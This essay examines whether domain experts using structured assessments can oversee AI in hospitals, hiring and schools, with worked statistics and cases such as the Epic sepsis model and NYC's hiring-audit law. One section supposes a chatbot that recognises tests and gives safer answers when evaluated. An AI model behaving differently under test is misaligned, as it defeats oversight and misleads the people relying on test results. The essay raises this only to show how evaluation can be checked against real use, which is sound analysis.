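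In 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react. Prosecutors later charged the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, but not Uber, the company testing the car. The operator may well have been careless, but people are known to be bad at the task Uber gave her, watching a machine that almost never needs help. A radiologist who signs for hundreds of AI findings a day could similarly end up legally responsible for errors that her workload made almost impossible to catch.

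### Testing oversight before relying on it

If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an organisation can't assume that its own will work. Ben Green makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, but policymakers have rarely checked whether people can do what the policies expect. If people can't, the requirement makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and reduces scrutiny without removing the danger. Green therefore proposes that agencies provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

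Johannes Walter made a more specific proposal in The Parliament Magazine while the EU AI Act was still a draft. High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Walter wanted this to include randomised controlled trials testing whether people can use a system's good advice and correct its bad advice. He argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its existing form. In his own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Article 14 of the final Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it does not require a trial to show that oversight is effective in practice.

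For the haemorrhage program, such a trial could randomly assign scans to radiologists working alone or with the program, and compare both with the program by itself. The hospital would need scans with known correct answers and a realistic workload. It would also have to count both how often radiologists overrode the program when it was right and how often they missed its errors. Most of the studies with planted errors do not report these separately.

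Accurate systems make few errors, so it is hard to measure how often experts catch them. If a program is wrong on 3 per cent of scans, 1,000 scans will contain about 30 errors. If radiologists catch 21 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent. Planting extra errors would give a more precise figure, but radiologists who see errors more often may also check more carefully than usual. A hospital could reduce this problem by planting a few errors in routine work over many months, as long as someone stopped them before they reached a patient's record. Small clinics and lenders will rarely have enough cases to do this alone, so they would have to pool their results or rely on trials run elsewhere by the vendor or a regulator.

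## What reviewing single outputs cannot show

The visibility premise is that an overseer can see what matters about a system in the outputs they review. For a system such as the haemorrhage program, this is true of some failures, but the evidence of others lies outside those outputs.

### Where to find the evidence

| Where the evidence lies | Example | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| In one output | The program marks a calcium deposit as a bleed | The scan and the skill to read it |
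| In many outputs taken together | The program misses twice the share of bleeds in one group of patients | Correct answers for many scans, sorted by group |
| In the data and design | The developer tested the program on scans it had also used for training | Documentation, or the data itself |
| In behaviour that changes with circumstances | A chatbot gives safer answers in tests than to patients | Records of real use as well as test results |

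Counting errors by group over weeks or months is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Some faults leave evidence in more than one place. Nobody could discover the reused scans by reading the program's reports, but a local test might show that the program was less accurate than the developer claimed.

The next three examples use invented systems and figures to show how many cases an assessor would have to examine.

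### Rare failures

A hospital is considering a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. Very occasionally, it tells someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. The hospital wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are dangerous.

If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each answer would have a 0.999 chance of being safe, and the chance that *n* answers were all safe would be 0.999ⁿ, which is just under 5 per cent for 3,000 answers. So if doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find nothing dangerous, the hospital has the assurance it wants. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

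A doctor who has read 300 safe answers can therefore rule out only a rate of dangerous answers above about 1 per cent, which is ten times the hospital's limit. Her experience would also reassure her more than it should, because with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 she has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers among 300.

Even 3,000 is optimistic, because it assumes that the doctors recognise every dangerous answer. If they recognise only 70 per cent of them, they need to check about 4,300 answers for the same assurance. Even if they recognise every one, finding a single dangerous answer raises the total to about 4,700, provided they find no others. At three minutes each, checking 3,000 answers takes 150 hours, and the hospital may have to start again when the developer updates the chatbot.

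Doctors could use their expertise to find failures faster by writing difficult cases, such as heart attacks without chest pain. A single dangerous answer may be enough to reject the chatbot. But difficult cases do not show how often it fails in ordinary use, so the hospital would still need a random sample to estimate the rate.

### Differences between groups

Suppose that 5 per cent of the chatbot's users speak little English. A random sample of 3,000 answers will include about 150 to these users. If all 150 are safe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the failure rate for this group, twenty times the rate the hospital was willing to accept. The hospital would need to sample about 60,000 answers at random to get 3,000 from this group.

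It could instead sample 3,000 answers directly from this group, which would take a twentieth of the work. It could do this only if it had recorded which users speak little English and someone had suspected that language mattered. A nurse who works with these patients may be more likely to suspect this than a statistician.

Comparing groups can take a long time even when errors are common. Suppose the haemorrhage program misses 10 per cent of bleeds in most patients and 20 per cent in a group that accounts for one bleed in twenty. By a standard calculation, the hospital needs roughly 90 bleeds from the smaller group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it sees twenty bleeds a month, one of them from this group, collecting 90 will take more than seven years, however good its radiologists are.

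### Drift

A program's accuracy may fall from 92 per cent to 88 per cent after the hospital replaces a scanner. A radiologist who checks 20 of its findings a week should expect an average of 1.6 errors a week before the change and 2.4 after it. She will see three or more errors in about 21 per cent of weeks before the change and 44 per cent after. She is unlikely to notice the decline from her weekly checks, because such weeks are common either way.

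The hospital can detect the decline by keeping records. If it knows that accuracy used to be 92 per cent, it needs about 320 checked findings for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. One radiologist would take 16 weeks to collect them, while ten radiologists pooling their results would take less than two. None of them has to know how the program works, but somebody has to set up the shared record and decide how large a fall should trigger an investigation.

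### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented real case of a fault that was hard to see at the bedside involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that regularly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

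Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, their figures imply these results:

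| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. A doctor who received the alerts would probably have noticed that most were false, but the misses would have been much harder to notice because they produced nothing for her to review. When she diagnosed sepsis in a patient without an alert, she had a sick patient to treat and little reason to record a failure of the software. To count the misses, Wong and colleagues needed the records of every stay and a definition of sepsis they could apply to all of them.

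Even a correct alert could be worthless if the doctor learned nothing new from it. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and co-author of the study, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. To leave out such alerts, Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

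A doctor reviewing one of the late alerts would see a patient with sepsis and a high score, and could reasonably call the alert correct. To judge whether it was useful, she would have to check when it arrived and what she would have done without it. A later study found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

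Epic objected to the 2021 findings. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the model was meant to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and that each health system had to choose its own balance between false alarms and missed cases. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table but not the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

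Other hospitals also got worse results than Epic had reported, though the results varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average AUC of 0.65. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A doctor who had learned how well the model worked in one hospital could therefore still misjudge its performance in another.

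In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. It outperformed the original in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. They found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

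False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far more alerts or missed cases than it intended. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

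According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the improved version of the software in August 2025, but more than 100 were still using the original, four years after Wong and colleagues published their first results.

### How many hospitals test their AI

More US hospitals now test AI tools thoroughly on their own patients. ONC's *Hospital trends in the use, evaluation, and governance of predictive AI* (2025), a brief from the federal office for health technology, gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI that reported such tests:

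| Test | Some or all models, 2023 | Some or all models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from hospitals testing more of their models, while the share that tested at least one hardly changed. The University of Minnesota, summarising research on the 2023 survey, said that 61 per cent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Those figures appear to count hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so comparing them with the 82 and 74 per cent for 2024 would confuse the two measures and greatly exaggerate the progress.

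*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that about 47 per cent of hospitals in the 2024 survey checked most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, while 33 per cent did none of the three for most of their models. Healthcare Dive reports that, in the 2023 data, hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. A small independent hospital that buys its software is therefore less likely to test it, although it equally needs to know whether the software works on its patients.

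Hospitals usually assign responsibility for evaluation to more than one group. In 2024, 66 per cent named an AI committee or task force as accountable, 60 per cent named heads of departments or divisions, and only 41 per cent named IT staff. Many of the committee members and department heads are presumably clinicians, so domain experts may already have a large part in system-level evaluation. But the survey question was about who was accountable, and those people may not be the ones who chose the sample and did the calculations. The survey also does not show how many committees include someone with measurement expertise.

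The answers are also weak evidence of the quality of the tests. One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and only about half of hospitals responded. A hospital that had checked 50 patients could give the same answer as one that had checked 50,000, but only the second could expect to find a rare failure or a difference affecting a small group.

Generative AI may make local testing harder. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61 per cent of hospitals had generative AI integrated with their patient records in 2025, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but to check a discharge summary, someone has to read it and compare it with the record. This brings back the disagreements and time pressure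 of output review on a larger scale.

### When a system behaves differently in tests

The calculations above assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. Some language models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test conversations from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

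A chatbot may recognise a test without behaving differently. But if it gives safer answers when it detects a test, 3,000 safe test answers put an upper limit on its failure rate only under test conditions. Testing another 30,000 would give the hospital a more precise estimate of that rate, but not of the failure rate in ordinary use. This is much less of a concern for a conventional risk model, which calculates its score from a fixed set of patient data.

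A hospital can reduce the problem by sampling answers the chatbot has given to real patients and comparing their failure rate with the rate on the test. Doctors are well suited to judging those answers. If the two rates differ, someone still has to work out whether the chatbot detected the test or the test questions were easier than real ones.

People change their behaviour in response to a system, which complicates evidence from real use. In their study of the new sepsis model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient might meet the definition of sepsis partly because of the alert. This would make the model look more accurate than it was, and a doctor reviewing one patient could not detect the effect. Wong and colleagues considered a large effect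 unlikely because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions.

### Wrong targets

Statistics can also mislead. If a system's outputs are compared with the wrong target, a good result may hide a serious fault. Defenders of expert oversight can fairly say that people who know the field are often the first to notice this.

The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Judged by cost, it treated Black and White patients alike, since those with the same score went on to cost about the same.

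But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to receive the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs for each race would have found nothing wrong.

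The team that discovered the problem consisted of physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Brian Powers, health-services researcher Christine Vogeli and economist Sendhil Mullainathan. Medical knowledge helped them see that the cost of a patient's care may not reflect the patient's need, and choose better measures of need, such as the number of chronic illnesses. They also needed statistics to compare patients with the same score, and access to the scores, the patients' records and the definition of the target. Obermeyer and Mullainathan also did research on machine learning, but the main comparison did not require inspecting the model's internal workings.

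Doctors at the hospital had been reviewing individual patients too. The algorithm referred people with moderately high scores to their primary-care doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. This is unsurprising, because a doctor who sees one patient's score cannot tell that a White patient with the same score is healthier.

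The sepsis model had a similar fault. Singh's objection to billing codes depended on knowing that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. In both cases, domain knowledge exposed a problem that the developer's measure of accuracy would not have revealed. This supports the weak conclusion that domain experts are necessary. The cases do not show that experts usually notice such problems, since wrong targets that nobody notices don't become case studies. Researchers with large datasets established both faults, so the cases give less support to the strong conclusion that a domain expert with a structured assessment is enough.

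Still, raising the basic objection to using cost as a measure of need requires no knowledge of statistics. A nurse or social worker could have raised it before the algorithm scored any patients, if someone had told her what it predicted. Her expertise would have been more useful for reviewing the design than the scores.

To do that, she needs information that vendors may not supply. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that auditors need traceable data, system logs and documentation of how developers built and tested a system. They report that developers often treat this documentation as time-consuming and optional. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but a hospital outside the EU may have to require the vendor to disclose the target before it buys the software.

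## What structured assessments add

Most domain experts have no training in producing the counts, tests and documentation that reveal faults such as drift, rare failures and unequal error rates. According to the structure premise, a well-made assessment can make up for this lack of training and make the experts' verdicts more consistent.

### How structure can improve a judgement

Suppose a doctor has to judge a discharge summary that an AI system wrote for a patient going home after surgery. If she only asks herself whether it is good, she will form an overall impression, which fluent writing may improve more than it should. A structured assessment can help in several ways.

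A structured assessment can split the judgement into parts. A doctor, for example, checks separately whether the medicines are right, whether there is a follow-up date and whether the patient would know which symptoms need urgent help. Separate questions are especially useful for catching omissions, which a doctor might otherwise fill in mentally.

A structured assessment can also have the expert set her criteria beforehand. If she has already decided that every summary must list the signs of infection, she is less likely to relax that standard for one that reads well.

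A structured assessment can collect several people's verdicts on the same output independently. Suppose three doctors each wrongly approve one bad summary in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote without conferring, the majority will approve a bad summary about 10 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If two of them follow the most senior, the rate stays at 20 per cent. It also stays there if a shared gap in knowledge leads all three to make the same mistakes, even if they never confer.

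Finally, a procedure can combine the answers by a fixed rule, so that the same answers always produce the same verdict. If the rule is a simple average, good scores for tone and layout can offset a lethal dose. The designer can prevent this by making certain errors an automatic failure, but she needs a doctor to tell her which ones.

Structured assessments mainly reduce carelessness and inconsistency. A checklist can remind the doctor to check something she would not have thought of, but she still has to be able to check it.

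### Clinical and statistical judgement

The best evidence that rules help predates modern AI by decades. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining information about a person, for example to predict whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In clinical judgement, a professional weighs the information in her head, while statistical judgement uses a formula or table. Meehl found about twenty studies, and in all but one the statistical method did at least roughly as well as the professionals.

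William Grove and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Statistical methods kept their advantage even when the clinicians were more experienced.

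These studies compared ways of combining information, and clinicians often collected the information that went into the formula. They therefore support having the expert report what she sees and using a rule to turn her observations into a verdict. The exact weights may not matter much, since Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas with equal weights often predict nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. But the formula has to include the right items, and researchers could check this only because they knew what had happened to the prisoners or patients. The author of an AI rubric usually has no such outcomes to check it against.

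Formulas also miss unusual facts. In Meehl's own example, a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema will fail in the week he breaks his leg. Structured professional judgement, a common method for assessing the risk of violence, is meant to allow for this by leaving the final decision to the expert. With the HCR-20, one of the best-known tools, a psychologist or psychiatrist rates twenty factors: ten about the person's history, five about their current state and five about their future circumstances. She then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings.

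In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed tools for predicting violence and other offending, including formulas and structured professional judgement. Their data covered 24,827 people in 73 samples. In the typical sample for violence, 41 per cent of the people rated as moderate or high risk went on to be violent, while 91 per cent of those rated low risk did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying people who could safely be released than at justifying detention. Most of the people they flagged did not become violent, even though the tools come with manuals, training and years of follow-up research, so an AI questionnaire without any follow-up research deserves less confidence.

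### Four kinds of instrument

"Structured assessment" covers instruments that leave very different amounts for the expert to decide:

| Instrument | What the domain expert supplies | What the designer has already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Output rubric | A verdict on each criterion for one output | The criteria, their weights and how to combine them |
| Impact-assessment questionnaire | Facts about the setting, the people affected and the likely harms | Which harms to include and which answers indicate high risk |
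| Audit checklist | Evidence that an organisation meets each requirement | The requirements and what counts as evidence |
| No-code testing tool | Test cases, reference answers and an interpretation of the scores | The available metrics, how they work and the default thresholds |

Output rubrics rely most on domain knowledge, and experts can both write and apply them, as physicians did for HealthBench. But a rubric makes verdicts consistent only to the extent that it determines the answer. The Thai bar examiners disagreed where the marking rules were incomplete, and the three psychiatrists disagreed widely even though they used the same calibrated rubric.

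Organisations usually complete an impact assessment before they use a system. Canada's federal departments, for example, fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. A benefits officer is well placed to describe what happens to a family after a claim is wrongly refused, but she doesn't decide how many points her answer adds. Most of her answers describe the plan and its setting, so they can show that a system needs careful testing but not how well it works.

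Safety audits commonly use checklists, alongside interviews and other methods. Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI* that such audits can become box-ticking exercises that create a false sense of security. A hospital could satisfy an item about monitoring for drift by producing a policy document, even if nobody had looked at the figures for a year.

Gren and Dobslaw recommend no-code tools, which let people run tests without programming, because domain experts may be unfamiliar with managing a set of tests or validating a system methodically. They also want departments such as finance and human resources to hire experts who are "tech-savvy enough" to build and maintain those tests, which suggests that they don't expect software alone to solve the problem. An expert using a no-code tool may still have to choose a fair sample and interpret the result, both of which require measurement expertise.

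### What LLM-FACETS measures

Lucas and colleagues designed LLM-FACETS, their browser-based testing tool, for three kinds of user. A technical expert, such as an engineer, uses it to find out why a system is making things up. A domain expert, such as a clinical pharmacologist, assesses whether a system is reliable in her field. A compliance officer collects evidence for regulators. The recommended metrics differ for each user, and the domain expert's are faithfulness scores and a "jury" of several AI models that judge the same answer.

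Faithfulness applies to systems that retrieve documents before answering. An AI model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved text:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

If an answer makes five claims and the documents support three of them, its faithfulness score is 0.6. The score is easy to misread. Lucas and colleagues, in one of their own examples, take 0.6 to mean that three of five claims are unsupported, but by their definition two are. The tool also lists the unsupported claims, so a careful user could catch this mistake.

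A correctly calculated score can also mislead. An answer that repeats an outdated protocol scores 1, while a true statement missing from the documents lowers the score. Every claim counts equally. If a hospital's triage assistant makes nine supported claims and one unsupported claim that a patient with chest pain can wait until morning, its answer has a faithfulness of 0.9, above the target of 0.85 that Lucas and colleagues give as an example. Failing to tell the patient to call an ambulance would not lower the score. A nurse could spot these problems by reading the answer, but she might not read it if she trusted the score.

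Token probabilities are even harder to interpret. A language model writes text in fragments called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. LLM-FACETS colours each token by the probability the model gave it, from dark green for 0.8 or more to red for less than 0.2. Lucas and colleagues describe this as a way for people without mathematical training to see when a model is "guessing".

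The probability measures how strongly the model favoured that token, not how likely the statement is to be true. If a model is split evenly between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, either may appear in yellow although both are right. A model that has learned a common medical myth may repeat it in dark green. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities mean different things in different models, and they recommend the probabilities for technical experts, not domain experts. Even when colours replace the numbers, a user still needs to know what the probabilities measure.

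In another technical step, users should choose at least two metrics for the same property, and the tool flags pairs whose correlation is below 0.5. A pharmacologist would have to know, for example, that two metrics can correlate closely because both favour long answers, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

### What the LLM-FACETS checks covered

Lucas and colleagues report checking 18 metric implementations against standard software libraries. They give results for four families of metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore), which compare an answer's wording or meaning with a reference text. The largest error was below 0.00001, so the software calculates these scores correctly.

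However, these families account for only 11 of the 18 metrics the paper lists. The other seven include faithfulness and the jury, the two recommended for domain experts. An AI model produces these scores, so there is no standard calculation to check them against. Lucas and colleagues instead ran the AI-judged metrics five times with one model, GPT-4o mini, and the scores varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.05. This test can't detect an error the AI judge makes consistently, such as approving the same dangerous answer all five times.

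They did not test any domain expert's decisions. They say that formal user studies with domain experts and compliance officers have not yet taken place, and their pharmacologist is hypothetical. She uploads clinical questions with reference answers, writes a rubric for the AI judge and looks at the lowest-scoring answers. If the judges on the jury disagree about one, she reads their reasoning and decides for herself.

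This is a sensible way to use a pharmacologist's time, but it points her to answers that the AI judges have already marked down or disagreed about. If all the judges accept an answer that recommends a dangerous drug combination, it will be near the bottom of her list. Lucas and colleagues admit that a larger jury cannot remove biases that its members share. To find out how often all the judges miss such an error, she would also need to read a random sample of highly rated answers. The missing study would give experts real outputs with known faults and compare the decisions they made with the tool, without it and with a plain checklist.

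### An assurance process for specialists

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader assessment. It uses "assurance" to mean examining how an organisation built and runs an AI system as well as the results. An outside assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and then grades each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

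The process is intended for experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. A doctor or a housing officer would normally be one of the people interviewed. Kim and colleagues therefore provide little support for the strong conclusion that a domain expert with a structured assessment is sufficient, and they do not claim to.

Two of the researchers tried the process on two systems. One was a document tagger that a large company had already withdrawn, and the other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed 11 people, then gave six outside experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinion of the process. The interviews exposed some serious problems. One of the document tagger's designers described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". The company had built it partly to show that it was doing something with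 AI, and had not properly consulted the employees who would use it.

Those employees could have raised this objection early, without any technical knowledge, if someone had asked them. The structured assessment helped here by making sure that someone did. The technical questions worked less well. One housing agency employee said the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking that the answers might not have helped.

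Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, documentation or performance results during the trial, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of outcomes. They also did not have two teams grade the same system independently. Some of the outside experts expected assessors to grade inconsistently, which seems likely when two grades differ by whether a system follows "some" or "most" best practices. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, but many such tools have less. They cite a review that found no evidence of usability or effectiveness for about two-thirds of responsible AI tools.

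### A template for planning oversight

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework for human oversight into a template. Users describe the task and the AI system, then who oversees the system, what authority and tools the overseers have, and how they monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. Teams of co-authors completed the template for each of the paper's four example fields.

Filling in the template helped reveal gaps. In the hiring example, two people had formal responsibility for oversight, and each might have left a problem to the other. A human-resources manager could find this kind of fault without knowing machine learning, and the template could help her.

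Users can fill in a field of the template without answering it well. One field is for the process that overseers will use to assess risk, but in the hiring example the entry names the main risk, inaccurate transcription, without describing a process. The entry on decision rules leaves overseers to use their training, duties and discretion. Users may also omit or change fields that don't suit them. This makes the template easier to apply, but a missing entry could mean either that the field was irrelevant or that the user didn't know the answer.

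Other fields in the template require information that someone else has to produce, such as a list of the system's known failures. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers needed a combination of domain, technical and governance expertise. They do not report a trial with independent users. The template is best treated as a planning aid for a team, and there is no evidence yet that one person can use it to do the team's work.

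### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required a structured assessment of hiring software since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law, Local Law 144, as the first of its kind in the United States. The law covers automated tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

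The main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors calculate it by sex and by race or ethnicity. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law does not set a minimum ratio.

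The ratio does not measure whether the tool selects good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. A recruiter could tell the auditor whether the selected candidates were good at the job, but the required calculation does not use that information.

Tools that score candidates instead of selecting them raise another problem. For these tools, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If those 50 men score between 80 and 100 and those 50 women between 51 and 70, an employer who interviews the top 20 will interview only men. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this metric cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores such differences, and finds that it could also fail on real recruitment data. An earlier draft of the rules compared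 average scores, which the paper criticises for the same reason.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites research by Groves and colleagues that found only 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers.

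Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tool is covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which under the city's rules means that the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other or overrules other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by saying that its managers treat the score as one consideration among several. A score may influence managers even when they don't intend to follow it, so this exempts some cases where an audit would be useful.

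These are all faults in the design of the assessment. The law and its rules omit accuracy, use a weak metric and let employers decide whether they are covered. A competent auditor could follow the rules and still miss the bias in the invented example.

The evidence about auditors is thinner. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out audits under the law, treats checks on governance and risk as prerequisites for a rigorous calculation of bias. An auditor who did only the calculation could also comply, so two published audits may look similar but rest on very different amounts of work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work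 for an auditing firm, built software to automate these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also reports problems with the reliability of the data, which automation cannot fix.

The clearest failures were in enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

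The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. This was partly because the law relies on employers to reveal that it applies to them. Enforcement may be improving. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says the agency has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner. That could produce many more audits, but they would still use the same metric.

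### Is the system accurate enough for its purpose?

Many assessments include some version of the question "Does the model perform well enough to deploy?" Kim and colleagues, for example, define testing and validation as determining that it does. Answering the question takes more knowledge than its wording suggests.

Suppose a school is considering software that predicts which pupils will fail a reading test at the end of the year, so that it can give them extra tuition. The vendor reports that the software is 92 per cent accurate. A teacher with only a yes-or-no question in front of her would probably answer yes. But here are the results behind that figure, for 500 pupils at another school:

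| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 435 | 450 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The software was right about 460 pupils, or 92 per cent. A program that never flagged anyone would also have been right about 460. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for this decision. The teacher needs measurement expertise, or a form written by someone who has it, to know which figures to use instead.

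Once she has the table, she can use her own expertise to judge whether it is worth tutoring 25 pupils who don't need it to reach 25 who do, and how serious it is to miss the other 15. She also knows what the school would do without the software. If its teachers could draw up a list of 50 pupils that included 30 of the 40 who would fail, the school would do better to ask them than to use the software.

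She then needs to know whether the table's results apply to her own school. The vendor may have tested the software on the same pupils it used for training, which would inflate the results. The other school may have had very different pupils, and 40 failures are too few to give a precise estimate. Once her school starts using the software, some pupils who would have failed will pass because of the tuition, and a simple count will include them as false alarms. Detecting these problems takes measurement expertise, information from the vendor, and perhaps help from a machine-learning specialist with questions about the training data.

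A better form would replace the single question with requests for specific evidence. It could require the vendor to fill in the table using pupils whose data wasn't used to train the software, calculate how many of the failing pupils the software found, and show the teachers' own predictions alongside. The teacher would then only need to judge whether these pupils resemble hers and whether the benefits justify the mistakes, which she is qualified to do. Such a form can supply much of the statistical knowledge she lacks, but not the results, so if the vendor leaves the table empty, she should answer that she doesn't know.

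### Who makes the technical judgement

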